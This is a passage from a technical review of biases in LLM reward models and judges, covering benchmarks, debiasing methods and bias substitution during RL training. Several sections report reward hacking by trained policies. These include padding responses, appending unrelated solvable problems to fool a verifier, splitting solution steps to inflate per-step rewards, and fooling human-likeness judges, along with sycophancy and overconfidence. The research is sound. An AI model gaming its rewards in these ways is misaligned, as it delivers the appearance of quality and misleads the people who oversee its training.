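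Qwen3-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B allow a closer comparison because they share a base model. Qwen3-8B, used as a judge that writes its verdict, has an average rate of 20.8%, while the scalar model that Skywork's developers trained from it has a rate of 11.4%. The Skywork model also learned from a large, carefully filtered set of preference data, so the difference doesn't show that scalar scoring is better in itself. But good data evidently improved robustness more than written judgements did here.

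Language models fine-tuned specifically as judges did badly. The four in the benchmark had overall rates between 23.9% and 42.4%, and one, Auto-J-13B, changed 73.8% of its correct verdicts when the worse response was longer. DeepSeek-GRM is also a fine-tuned judge, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it, and it is much larger than these four, which have 7 to 13 billion parameters.

The filtering may favour generative judges. The researchers dropped any pair on which Gemini-2.5-Pro, itself a generative judge, disagreed with the human label after the rewriting. Some of these pairs were unsuitable because the rewriting had reversed which response was better. In others, the added feature may have misled Gemini, and might have misled similar judges too. The filter removed 42% of the length pairs and 21% of the sentiment pairs. The human check covered only pairs that passed the filter, so it can't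 show how many of the removed pairs were good test cases.

Verdicts can also change for reasons other than bias, because rewriting can alter a response in other ways and a judge may give different verdicts on the same pair. If a feature misleads a judge, many more verdicts should change from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, 1,087 verdicts became wrong and 118 became right, which cut its accuracy from 69% to 48%. For Claude, the numbers were 384 and 291, and its accuracy fell by only about two points. For Skywork-Llama-8B, they were 288 and 243, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.056).

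The net change, by contrast, may understate the bias. The filter kept only pairs that Gemini judged correctly after the change, so the changed pairs may be easier than the originals. The bias also shows in the scalar models' scores. On average, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the better response 9.15 points higher before the change and 8.54 points higher after it. For an older Skywork model, the gap fell from 8.23 to 5.76 points. The newer model therefore still has the bias, though a smaller one.

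The gender and race results also call for caution because a response that opens with "I am black" looks odd, especially from an AI system. A judge may mark it down for the irrelevant sentence rather than for the identity it mentions. Testing a neutral sentence in the same place would help separate the two effects.

### What training against the biases achieved

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges to resist these features. GPT-4o wrote extra rejected responses that contained subtle errors and prominently displayed one of the features. For context and position biases, the researchers altered the presentation as in the benchmark. They trained generative judges to give correct verdicts, first by imitating GPT-4o's reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. They trained scalar models to score the good response above all the rejected ones at once.

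| Model | Training | Sensitivity rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, changed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Generative, Qwen2.5-7B | against biases | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5-7B | against biases | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |
| Scalar, Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% |
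| Scalar, Llama-3.1-8B | against biases | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% |

With ordinary training, the generative Qwen2.5-7B judge was less sensitive to the biases than the scalar model from the same base, but also less accurate on the original pairs. After training against the biases, the two models' sensitivity rates were almost equal. This comparison is approximate because the generative model's rate also includes the context and position tests. Losses on other benchmarks were modest. All three models lost between 2.6 and 4 points on JudgeBench, while on RM-Bench the scalar models gained slightly and the generative one lost 2.5 points.

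After this training, all three models were more accurate on the changed pairs than on the originals. This may be partly because the changed pairs were easier. The models may also have learned to treat an attractive format or a confident tone as a sign of a bad response. Both the training data and the benchmark attached these features to rejected responses, so a judge could improve its result by penalizing them. Testing the models with the same features added to the better responses would show whether the training removed the biases or reversed them.

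Zhou and colleagues also tested OffsetBias, the debiasing pairs in DeepSeek-GRM's training data. Adding these pairs lowered the scalar models' rates only slightly, from 33.3% to 29.6% and from 31.2% to 27.7%. The researchers used a different method to train the generative judge on this data, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of OffsetBias. But the small reduction for scalar models is a reason not to assume that OffsetBias removed DeepSeek-GRM's biases.

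The researchers also directly tested the effect of written reasons. They first trained one version of the Qwen2.5-7B judge to give verdicts without reasons and others to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, then put all versions through the same reinforcement learning. The sensitivity rate was 14.3% for the version that started without reasons, 10.8% for the one that started from GPT-4o's reasoning, 12.1% with DeepSeek-R1's and 14.1% with Gemini-2.0-Flash's. Reasons therefore lowered the rate by at most 3.5 points, while adding the data about biases lowered it by about 10 points.

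Reward models that write out their judgements may generalise less well than those that only output a score. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 reward models on long responses in question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and reasoning. They found that classifiers, which output a score without text, generalised better than generative models trained on the same data. This is evidence against a general rule that generative models are the safer choice for varied tasks, although the DeepSeek-GRM paper emphasises their strength there. For both kinds of model, accuracy varied with the length of the response and the position of an error within it, but the patterns differed between the two.

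### An empathy reward in reinforcement learning

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared generative and scalar reward models by training a policy against each. They were training a companion chatbot at the company NatureSelect and needed a reward for empathy, which no rule can check.

Researchers trained generative judges of different sizes and a scalar model, WorldPM-72B, on the same preference pairs. The scalar model scored 98.0% on the test set, against 93.3% for the largest generative judge. On responses from a different language model, the scores were 78.3% and 69.0%. The test was stricter for the generative judge, which had to choose correctly with the two responses shown in both orders.

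When the scalar model was used for reinforcement learning, the policy's responses grew to the maximum length within a few training steps, whatever their quality. The preferred responses in the training data were usually longer, and the scalar model had learned to reward length itself. The generative judge was trained on the same pairs, but when it was used instead, the reward rose steadily and the responses didn't lengthen in this way.

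Part of this advantage came from how the researchers calculated the reward. The generative judge compared each response with a good reference answer and gave a reward only if the response was better. The scalar model at first scored each response alone on a continuous scale. When the researchers gave it reference answers too, reward hacking began after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. Switching to an all-or-nothing reward also delayed the hacking. Neither change prevented it, so the generative judge itself may also have helped. But the run with the generative judge also included a separate reward for sounding human, which could have discouraged very long replies.

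Policies can also hack generative judges, as happened with an early version of that second reward. Zhang and colleagues first asked existing language models to decide whether a reply came from a person or a machine. The reward kept rising while the policy wrote strange replies that fooled the judge. On a test set of such replies that the researchers collected by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 12.5% correctly, GPT-5 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32.3%.

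The researchers then trained their own judges, which also reasoned in words. One was given only the reply and classified 90.6% of the collected examples correctly, but a policy trained against it learned to write natural-sounding replies that made little sense in the conversation. Another was also given the conversation. It classified only 31.3% correctly, yet it was the only judge the researchers considered usable for training. The collected examples contained tricks that had worked on earlier judges, so they couldn't show how a policy would fool a new one.

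When Zhang and colleagues trained the empathy judge only for correct verdicts, its training reward soon levelled off and its accuracy on held-out pairs then declined. Its accuracy kept improving when they multiplied this reward by a score for the quality of the judge's reasoning.

The finished chatbot, Echo-N1, succeeded in 14 of 30 simulated conversations, while the model it started from succeeded in none. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored these conversations and had also written the reference answers for training, so Echo-N1 improved by Gemini's standards, but people might judge it differently.

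### Solved problems and step counts in mathematics

Reward hacking is easier to detect in mathematics, because a program can compare the policy's answers with the known ones. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained three generative reward models to check solutions. The first, ORM, gave only a final verdict of "Yes" or "No". PRM also marked each step as correct or incorrect, and PRM-CoT wrote a reason before each mark. All three started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Their training data came from another language model, which had checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdicts served as labels.

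On ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a solution, PRM did slightly better than PRM-CoT, with a score of 67.5 against 65.7. In reinforcement learning the order reversed. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, practised on 17,000 problems and then took six mathematics tests:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|
| None (the policy before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% |
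| Comparison with the known answer | 43.9% |
| PRM (marks without reasons) | 44.1% |
| PRM-CoT (marks with reasons) | 47.4% |

This is the best evidence here that written reasons can improve a reward. Two of the tests are so small that one more correct answer adds over 3 points, but PRM-CoT also scored higher on all six when results were averaged over 16 attempts at each problem. It even did better than a reward based on the known answers, perhaps because that reward also accepts a correct answer reached by faulty steps.

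These results depended on a set of formatting rules. A solution earned a reward only if it had one marked answer, one boxed expression and nothing after the answer. Without these rules, the policy learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model judged the added problem and approved the whole response. Writing out reasons did not prevent this, because the reasons were about the added problem. Under PRM and PRM-CoT, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Under ORM, the collapse came only after about 400 steps.

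Rewards for individual steps led to other tricks. In one version, the reward was

reward = 0.4 · (steps marked correct / all steps) + 0.6 · (1 if the final verdict is "Yes", otherwise 0)

Suppose a solution has five steps, three of them correct, and a wrong answer. It earns 0.4 · 3/5 = 0.24. If the policy splits the three correct steps into 18 smaller ones, 18 of 20 steps are correct and the reward rises to 0.4 · 18/20 = 0.36, though the answer is still wrong. The policy in the experiment learned to do this. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, by spelling out simple additions.

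Rahman and colleagues also tried a method that strengthens a step only if its mark agrees with the final verdict. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions again kept growing longer. PRM-CoT had trouble judging these long solutions and marked few steps as wrong, so most of the text kept its reward.

A third method divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, and the policy learned the opposite exploit, which was to stop dividing its solutions into steps. In a correct solution with five steps, each step earns 0.2. If the policy puts the whole solution into one step, that step earns 1. The training algorithm compared steps across different solutions, so it rated the single large step far above the small ones.

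Using the policy's own judgement as the reward also failed. Rahman and colleagues had the policy solve each problem 16 times and rewarded the most common answer. For about 150 training steps, this worked almost as well as checking against known answers. Then the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned the full reward. DeepSeek-V4 also takes its reward from the network being trained, but that network scores responses using rubrics instead of counting matching answers.

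## Removing biases, and biases that move to another feature

Developers who find that a scalar reward model favours some feature can adjust its scores, retrain it or change its internal calculations. Most published corrections weaken the bias they target, but they may not produce a better policy, because training can still raise the reward through any feature the correction didn't address.

### Penalties and calibration for length

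The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each unit of length:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − α · length(y)

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tests this with α = 0.001 per character, so a response that is 500 characters longer than another has to score half a point higher to draw level. In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), Huang, Qiu and colleagues replaced the fixed rate with a curve. Their method plots the rewards of many responses against length, fits a smooth curve f through the points, and subtracts it:

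corrected reward = r(x, y) − f(length(y))

This method assumes that the true reward doesn't depend on length. If the longer responses in the sample really are better, it also removes reward that they should get.

The table shows how both corrections changed the accuracy of two scalar models, GRM (2 billion parameters) and FsfairX (7 billion), on RM-Bench. GRM is unrelated to DeepSeek-GRM. The response with the more elaborate style is right in the easy comparisons and wrong in the hard ones.

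| Correction | GRM, easy | GRM, hard | FsfairX, easy | FsfairX, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |

Both corrections raise accuracy on the hard comparisons and lower it on the easy ones. Calibration almost closed the gap for GRM. It reversed the gap for FsfairX, which then did 20 points worse when the right response was the elaborate one. FsfairX's average accuracy was 71.3% before and after, so the average doesn't show the reversal.

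The same researchers used the corrected models to train policies. Each reward model scored five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, and DPO trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. With GRM, the length penalty cut the policy's win rate against a reference model from 47.5% to 40.2%, but raised its length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 44.5%. The policy's responses were 20% shorter than before DPO training, so the penalty did more than keep them from getting longer. It is hard to tell which win rate is more accurate, because the judge (GPT-4 Turbo) may favour longer responses even when they are no better, while the adjustment may discount useful detail.

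Calibration has a further weakness when it pools responses to different prompts. Suppose a reward model ignores length but gives higher scores to responses to essay prompts, which are also longer:

| Prompt | Words | Reward | Reward after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Simple question | 200 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Essay | 300 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Essay | 400 | 4 | 0.8 |

A straight line fitted to the four rewards rises by 0.008 points per word. Subtracting 0.008 points per word from each reward brings the correlation between reward and length to zero. But the shorter response to each prompt now scores 0.8 points higher than the longer one, although the original model scored them equally. Best-of-n would always pick the shorter one.

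### Removing a direction from the activations

Before a scalar reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in this space that corresponds to a bias. For length, they take the hidden states of verbose and concise correct solutions to the same maths problems and compute a difference of means:

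p = (mean h of verbose − mean h of concise) / ‖mean h of verbose − mean h of concise‖

The division gives p a length of 1. They then subtract the part of each hidden state that lies along p:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

With α = 1, nothing along p remains. To correct several biases at once, they first make the directions perpendicular to one another.

If the last layer is linear, the score is w·h + b, where w is a list of weights called the reward head. Substituting h′ gives

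new score = old score − α(w·p)(p·h)

p·h measures how strongly the model represents the response as verbose, and w·p measures how much the model rewards verbosity. Suppose w·p is 0.5, and p·h is 3 for a padded response and 1 for a concise one. At α = 1, the padded response loses 1.5 points and the concise one loses 0.5, which removes a padding bonus of 1 point. If the model penalises verbosity, w·p is negative and the padded response gains points. The method can therefore correct a bias in either direction, while a length penalty would worsen a bias against long responses.

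The results fit this account. Removing the length direction cut the correlation between score and length on Malik and colleagues' benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model, which favours long text. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalises padding, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31. The average accuracy of the five reward models on that benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no meaningful loss, but they allowed a margin of 5 points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

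Removing a direction for hedging ("I'm not entirely sure") also worked. The models then preferred hedged answers on questions they ranked wrongly and unhedged answers on questions they ranked correctly. Removing a direction for answer position reduced position bias in three of the five models.

The removal strength α matters when the direction also carries useful information. Fein and colleagues removed directions for stated confidence, then checked how well the confidence label each reward model scored highest predicted whether the model ranked the answers to a question correctly. At full strength, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35.

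This treatment did not work well for sycophancy, because the researchers couldn't reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. They also consider preferences for particular language models' writing styles hard to remove, because the style signal is mixed up with content and may depend on the prompt.

### Two length corrections under best-of-64

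*Reward Bias Substitution* compares post-hoc calibration with the removal of a length direction. For each prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses and each reward model picked the best, with and without a correction. Averaged over five reward models, calibration cut the size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests. By the usual measure, this is a success. The correlations within each prompt tell a different story:

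| Reward model | No correction | Direction removed | Calibration | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

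The win rates compare the corrected model's picks with the uncorrected model's and adjust for length. Calibration reversed the within-prompt correlation for all three Skywork models and strengthened it for AllenAI's. Calibration improved the selected responses for two reward models and worsened them for two, while removing a direction improved them for four of the five.

After calibration, all five models favoured longer solutions to the same GSM8K maths problem, four of them more strongly than before. This may be because harder problems need longer solutions and get lower rewards, so reward falls with length when the problems are pooled. Subtracting that trend would then add a bonus for length. Average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2% with calibration and rose to 62.8% with a direction removed.

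These differences are mostly small, and the researchers ran calibration at its default strength without tuning it for each reward model. Max Lamparth and Daniel Fein, listed first and second on the comparison paper, also developed the method that did better in it. Huang, Qiu and colleagues had reported only favourable results for calibration, including gains of 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rate after DPO. The correction evidently helps in some settings and harms in others, and the pooled correlation doesn't distinguish them.

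### Corrections during training

Developers can also try to stop a reward model from learning the bias. Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that longer responses no longer won more often. According to the survey in *Reward Bias Substitution*, this reduced the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The resulting policy beat the ordinary one in 57% of comparisons on the technical questions, but in only 44% on the synthetic dialogues.

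ODIN (Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains two reward heads, one to capture the effect of length and one to be uncorrelated with length, then discards the first. Chen and colleagues reported that this produced better policies at equal length. When Bu and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on WebGPT, its policy won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31%. They compared the policies at the same training step instead of at equal length, so the two results don't strictly contradict.

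An information-theoretic penalty targets more than correlation. In its simplest form, the training loss becomes

loss = preference loss + η · I(r; a)

where η sets the strength of the penalty. I(r; a) is the mutual information between the reward r and an attribute a, such as length. It measures how much knowing one reveals about the other, and it is zero only if they are independent. Suppose responses of 100, 200 and 300 words score 1, 3 and 1. The correlation between length and reward is zero, but the length still determines the reward, so the mutual information is positive and the penalty applies.

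DIR, by Li and colleagues (2026), uses a related idea called the information bottleneck, in which training keeps the information that predicts preferences and discards the rest. This can in principle handle biases of any form. According to the survey, DIR's experiments don't separate the reduction in bias from a general improvement on the tasks. Making the reward fully independent of a feature such as length may also be the wrong aim, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

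### Editing neurons and the reward head

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* proposes CIRM, a method that edits individual neurons while the reward model runs. It targets length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and word overlap with the prompt. On 500 benchmark examples, the researchers measured how strongly each neuron's activation correlates with each of these features. They then fixed the most strongly correlated neurons at their median values. The edited model estimates what the rewards would be if all responses had the same amount of each feature.

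The edit covered 1.7% of GRM's neurons and 0.085% of FsfairX's. It avoided the large losses that calibration caused on easy comparisons but achieved little on hard ones, where GRM gained 1.9 points and FsfairX lost 0.8. In the DPO test with Llama, both win rates rose for both reward models, by 1.5 to 4.4 points. Reduced bias is unlikely to explain the gain for FsfairX, because the edited model chose the longer response about as often as before (63.4% against 63.2%), and three of the other four features became slightly more common among its choices. The paper gives no margins of error for these win rates, so the gain may be due to chance.

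HARVE, by Liu, Bo and colleagues, changes only the reward head. For each type of flaw in their benchmark RewardHackBench, the researchers collect the training pairs on which the reward model wrongly prefers the flawed response. The average shift in hidden state from sound to flawed response gives a direction for that flaw. They combine the directions for three or four of the model's weakest categories and subtract the part of w that lies in the space they span:

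w_new = w − αPw

Here P is the projection onto that space. With a single direction p, the new score is again the old score minus α(w·p)(p·h). HARVE therefore does the same calculation as Fein and colleagues' method. It differs mainly in learning its directions from the model's own mistakes.

HARVE raised accuracy on the targeted categories by 15 to 36 points across eight reward models, while accuracy on the other categories changed by between −1.9 and +4.4 points. Liu, Bo and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on pairs from the benchmark's training set, mixed with general preference data. Fine-tuning helped less than HARVE on the targeted categories for every model, but on the other categories the better of two fine-tuned versions beat HARVE by about 2 to 4 points for five of the eight models. On the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, HARVE's average effect ranged from no change to a gain of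 21 points, though some individual scores fell. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, for example, rose from 32% to 64% on chat but fell from 36% to 29% on maths. The researchers tested only the hard comparisons, where a model that had learned to penalise elaborate responses would also do well.

For every model, HARVE also improved accuracy on a group of flaws labelled sycophantic. This seems to conflict with the finding that sycophancy resists linear removal, but the tests differ. RewardHackBench measures whether the model rejects responses that defer too much to the user or omit caveats. Fein and colleagues also checked whether the model still accepts a user's suggestion when the suggestion is right.

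*BiasReducer* starts from the observation that a reward model's most harmful bias varies from one dataset to another. It prepares a separate edit of the reward head for each of several attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each attribute a, it trains a detector z_a on preference pairs and on rewritten responses, then finds the direction in which the hidden state varies with the detector's output:

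C_a = Cov(h, z_a)

w_a = w − λ · (w·C_a / C_a·C_a) · C_a

BiasReducer uses the strength λ that changes the rewards most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a set limit. For a new dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly the rewards vary with each one and how much each edit would change the rewards. This ranking needs no preference labels. One version applies the top-ranked edit, and another combines several edits.

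The combined edits raised average accuracy across five reward models from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard comparisons of RM-Bench, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. On a set of human preferences in which style favours the rejected response, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. All three tests attach the misleading feature to the worse response, so, like HARVE, they would not reveal overcorrection. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against it.

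The strongest evidence for BiasReducer comes from training policies with GRPO, the algorithm that also trained DeepSeek-GRM. The reward model was RM-Mistral-7B, and Claude Sonnet 5 assessed the responses:

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needless verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
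| Qwen3-4B | edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Verbosity and sycophancy both fell without a clear loss of quality, so reducing one didn't increase the other. The table doesn't cover confidence or factual accuracy. RM-Mistral-7B gained the most from editing of the reward models on two of the three benchmarks, so other models may benefit less.

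### How a bias moves

Surface features tend to occur together. Language models often write longer responses when they are uncertain because they add qualifications, so a correction that penalizes length also penalizes hedging.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to give two responses to a question it can't answer reliably. One is a careful response of 200 tokens, which the reward model scores 10. The other is a confident guess of 120 tokens, which it scores 9.5. By the formula for π*, after training with β = 1 the policy gives the careful response 62% of the time. If the developer instead trains with a length penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, the careful response scores 2 and the guess 4.7, and the policy gives the careful response only 6% of the time. The penalty makes responses shorter on average, as the developer wanted, but it also makes confident guesses much more common.

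*Reward Bias Substitution* is named after this failure. It classifies corrections by whether the trained policy's true reward rises or falls, and whether the policy also changes in any biased feature that the correction did not target.

| True reward | Other biased features stay the same | Another biased feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | success | success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | no effect | substitution |
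| Falls | overcorrection | harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can occur because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker one would help. It can also occur because the feature carries real information about quality, as length does when a question needs a detailed answer. In that case, even a weak correction may do harm. Training policies with a range of correction strengths can distinguish the two causes.

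A change in either direction counts as a side effect, so a length correction that also made a policy less sycophantic would not count as a plain success, although few developers would object. How a correction is classified can also depend on the data used to fit it and the policy it is applied to. The paper proves that accuracy on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, so the evidence has to come from trained policies.

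### A length penalty that produced overconfidence

To test for substitution, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Llama-8B. They subtracted λ points per 100 tokens from the reward, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At each setting, they trained four policies with different random seeds, each for 600 steps on general requests.

They then asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers. The policies also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

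| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the strongest length penalty, responses were 17% shorter than without one. Confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points, and stated confidence became less predictive of whether an answer was right. None of these changes occurred without the penalty, so the penalty caused them. MMLU accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the correction a success. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, showed no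 clear trend.

The researchers class the result as harmful substitution. The harm is clear, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.52 for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8. The evidence that the optimisation pressure moved to confidence is weaker. Most of the growing gap between confidence and accuracy comes from the fall in accuracy, and a 4-point rise in stated confidence doesn't explain why the policy got so many more answers wrong. The researchers didn't directly test whether the reward model favoured confident responses more in the penalised runs, but infer it from earlier findings that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. They also didn't measure whether the penalised policies refused to answer more often.

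The penalty was also severe. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the better response about 9 points higher on average in the original pairs of JudgeBiasBench, so at λ = 8, cutting 100 tokens raises the penalised reward nearly as much as replacing a worse response with a better one. The bias it was meant to correct had hardly appeared, since training without the penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, though a limit of 256 tokens per response may have restricted this growth. The researchers also didn't adapt the penalty to the reward model's measured preference for length, as calibration does. The experiment shows that substitution can occur in ordinary training, but it used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, so it can't show how common substitution is.

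Other evidence that biases move to another feature is less direct. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of length penalty to three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal. The paper gives examples of this but does not measure it against unpenalised policies. In the DPO tests in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, both length corrections raised Gemma 2 9B's use of exclamation marks, from 0.50 per response to 0.66 and 0.62, when GRM chose the training pairs, but not when FsfairX did. In image recognition, Li and colleagues (2023) found that training a classifier to ignore one misleading cue made it rely more on another.

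Response length may also be linked to agreement with the user. The researchers analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were on average 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although the GRPO experiment found no such effect.

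### Thirty published corrections

*Reward Bias Substitution* applies the classification to 30 works on correcting biases in reward models or in DPO. Five show a fall in true reward in at least one setting. Twelve report better policies but don't track enough other features to rule out a side effect or a hidden loss. The remaining 13 don't measure the correction's effect on the policy's true reward or don't separate it from other changes. None provides enough evidence to establish a plain success.

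Some of the five failures are open to dispute. Two come from the survey's own best-of-64 comparison and affect only some of the reward models. A third is Park and colleagues' (2024) length penalty for DPO, which lowered the win rate on a summarisation task from about 56% to 45% at one setting. They described the drop as statistically insignificant, but by the survey's estimate it is significant. Each setting was trained only once, so neither calculation accounts for differences between runs.

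The standard for success is also strict, because it requires measurements that few researchers had reason to make before the classification existed. Many of the corrections may work as intended. The twelve works with better policies cover several methods and base models, and a gain in judged quality is some evidence of a real improvement even if other features changed. But in the GRPO experiment, TriviaQA accuracy fell while MMLU accuracy held steady, so a single measure of quality can miss serious harm. None of the 30 works measured how confident the trained policies became.

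## What evidence would show that a reward model is free of severe biases

Before testing whether a reward model is free of severe biases, one has to decide how large a bias must be to count as severe. Liu and colleagues write that a larger KL penalty helped to "avoid severe biases", but they give no figure for what counts as severe.

Other researchers have set thresholds for related questions. Fein and colleagues accepted corrections that lowered a reward model's benchmark accuracy by up to 5 points. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used a rule in their automated search to determine whether a bias exists, but it doesn't measure how much the bias matters. *Reward Bias Substitution* treats a change in a trained policy as zero if it is within experimental noise, so its threshold depends on measurement precision rather than harm.

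### Severity as movement of the policy

A more useful definition starts from what a bias does to a policy. By the formula for π*, a bonus of b points multiplies the odds of a response with the favoured feature by exp(b/β). A developer can turn this around. If the feature appears in a share p₀ of responses before training and the developer will accept a share of at most p₁ afterwards, the largest tolerable bonus is

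b_max = β · log( [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] )

Suppose 10% of responses flatter the user and the developer will accept 15%. The logarithm is then 0.46.

| KL penalty β | Largest tolerable bonus | How often the flattering one of two equally good responses wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 points | 61.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.046 points | 51.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.023 points | 50.6% |
| 0.02 | 0.009 points | 50.2% |

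The last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula. At a β of 0.05 or 0.02, both used in published experiments, a bias that hardly shows in pairwise comparisons can exceed the limit.

The severity of a bias also depends on how a developer uses the reward model. In training at β = 0.1, the 0.5-point bonus raises the share of flattering responses from 10% to 94%. Under best-of-16, the same bonus raises it only to about 20%, if the scores of otherwise similar responses have a standard deviation of 1. The reward model and its benchmark results are the same in both cases, so benchmark results alone can't show whether the bias is severe.

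But a large change in a policy's behavior isn't necessarily more harmful than a small one. Skywork-Llama-8B gives higher scores to triple spaces between words and to invented details. Tripling every space would be a large change but mostly a nuisance, while inventing details in one more response out of twenty would be a small change that misleads people. The developer therefore has to set different limits for different features and also measure the change in true reward.

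Real training may also change a policy less than the formula predicts, so the formula is more useful for warning of possible problems than for predicting what will happen. Skywork-Llama-8B scores elaborate responses higher on RM-Bench, yet policies trained against it at β = 0.02 without a length penalty hardly lengthened their responses.

Testing a generalist reward model is harder because its developers don't know which policy, β or n other people will use. They could still make a claim that others can check, for example that no feature on a published list becomes more common by over 5 percentage points when two named policies are trained against the reward model at β = 0.05 or above.

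### Benchmark accuracy and the resulting policies

Developers could avoid most of this work if benchmark accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting policy. It predicts quality fairly well for best-of-n. Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests using Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that has not had preference training. They then had each of 113 reward models pick the best response. A reward model's score on their benchmark, RewardBench 2, had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of its picks. They chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got most of the 16 responses right, which left the reward models little to choose between.

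The relationship largely disappears for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used each of 17 scalar reward models to train the same language model with PPO at β = 0.05. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows six of the 17 reward models. The best-of-16 column uses the seven tests, so its figures aren't comparable with those in the PPO column.

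| Starting model of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 21.9 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
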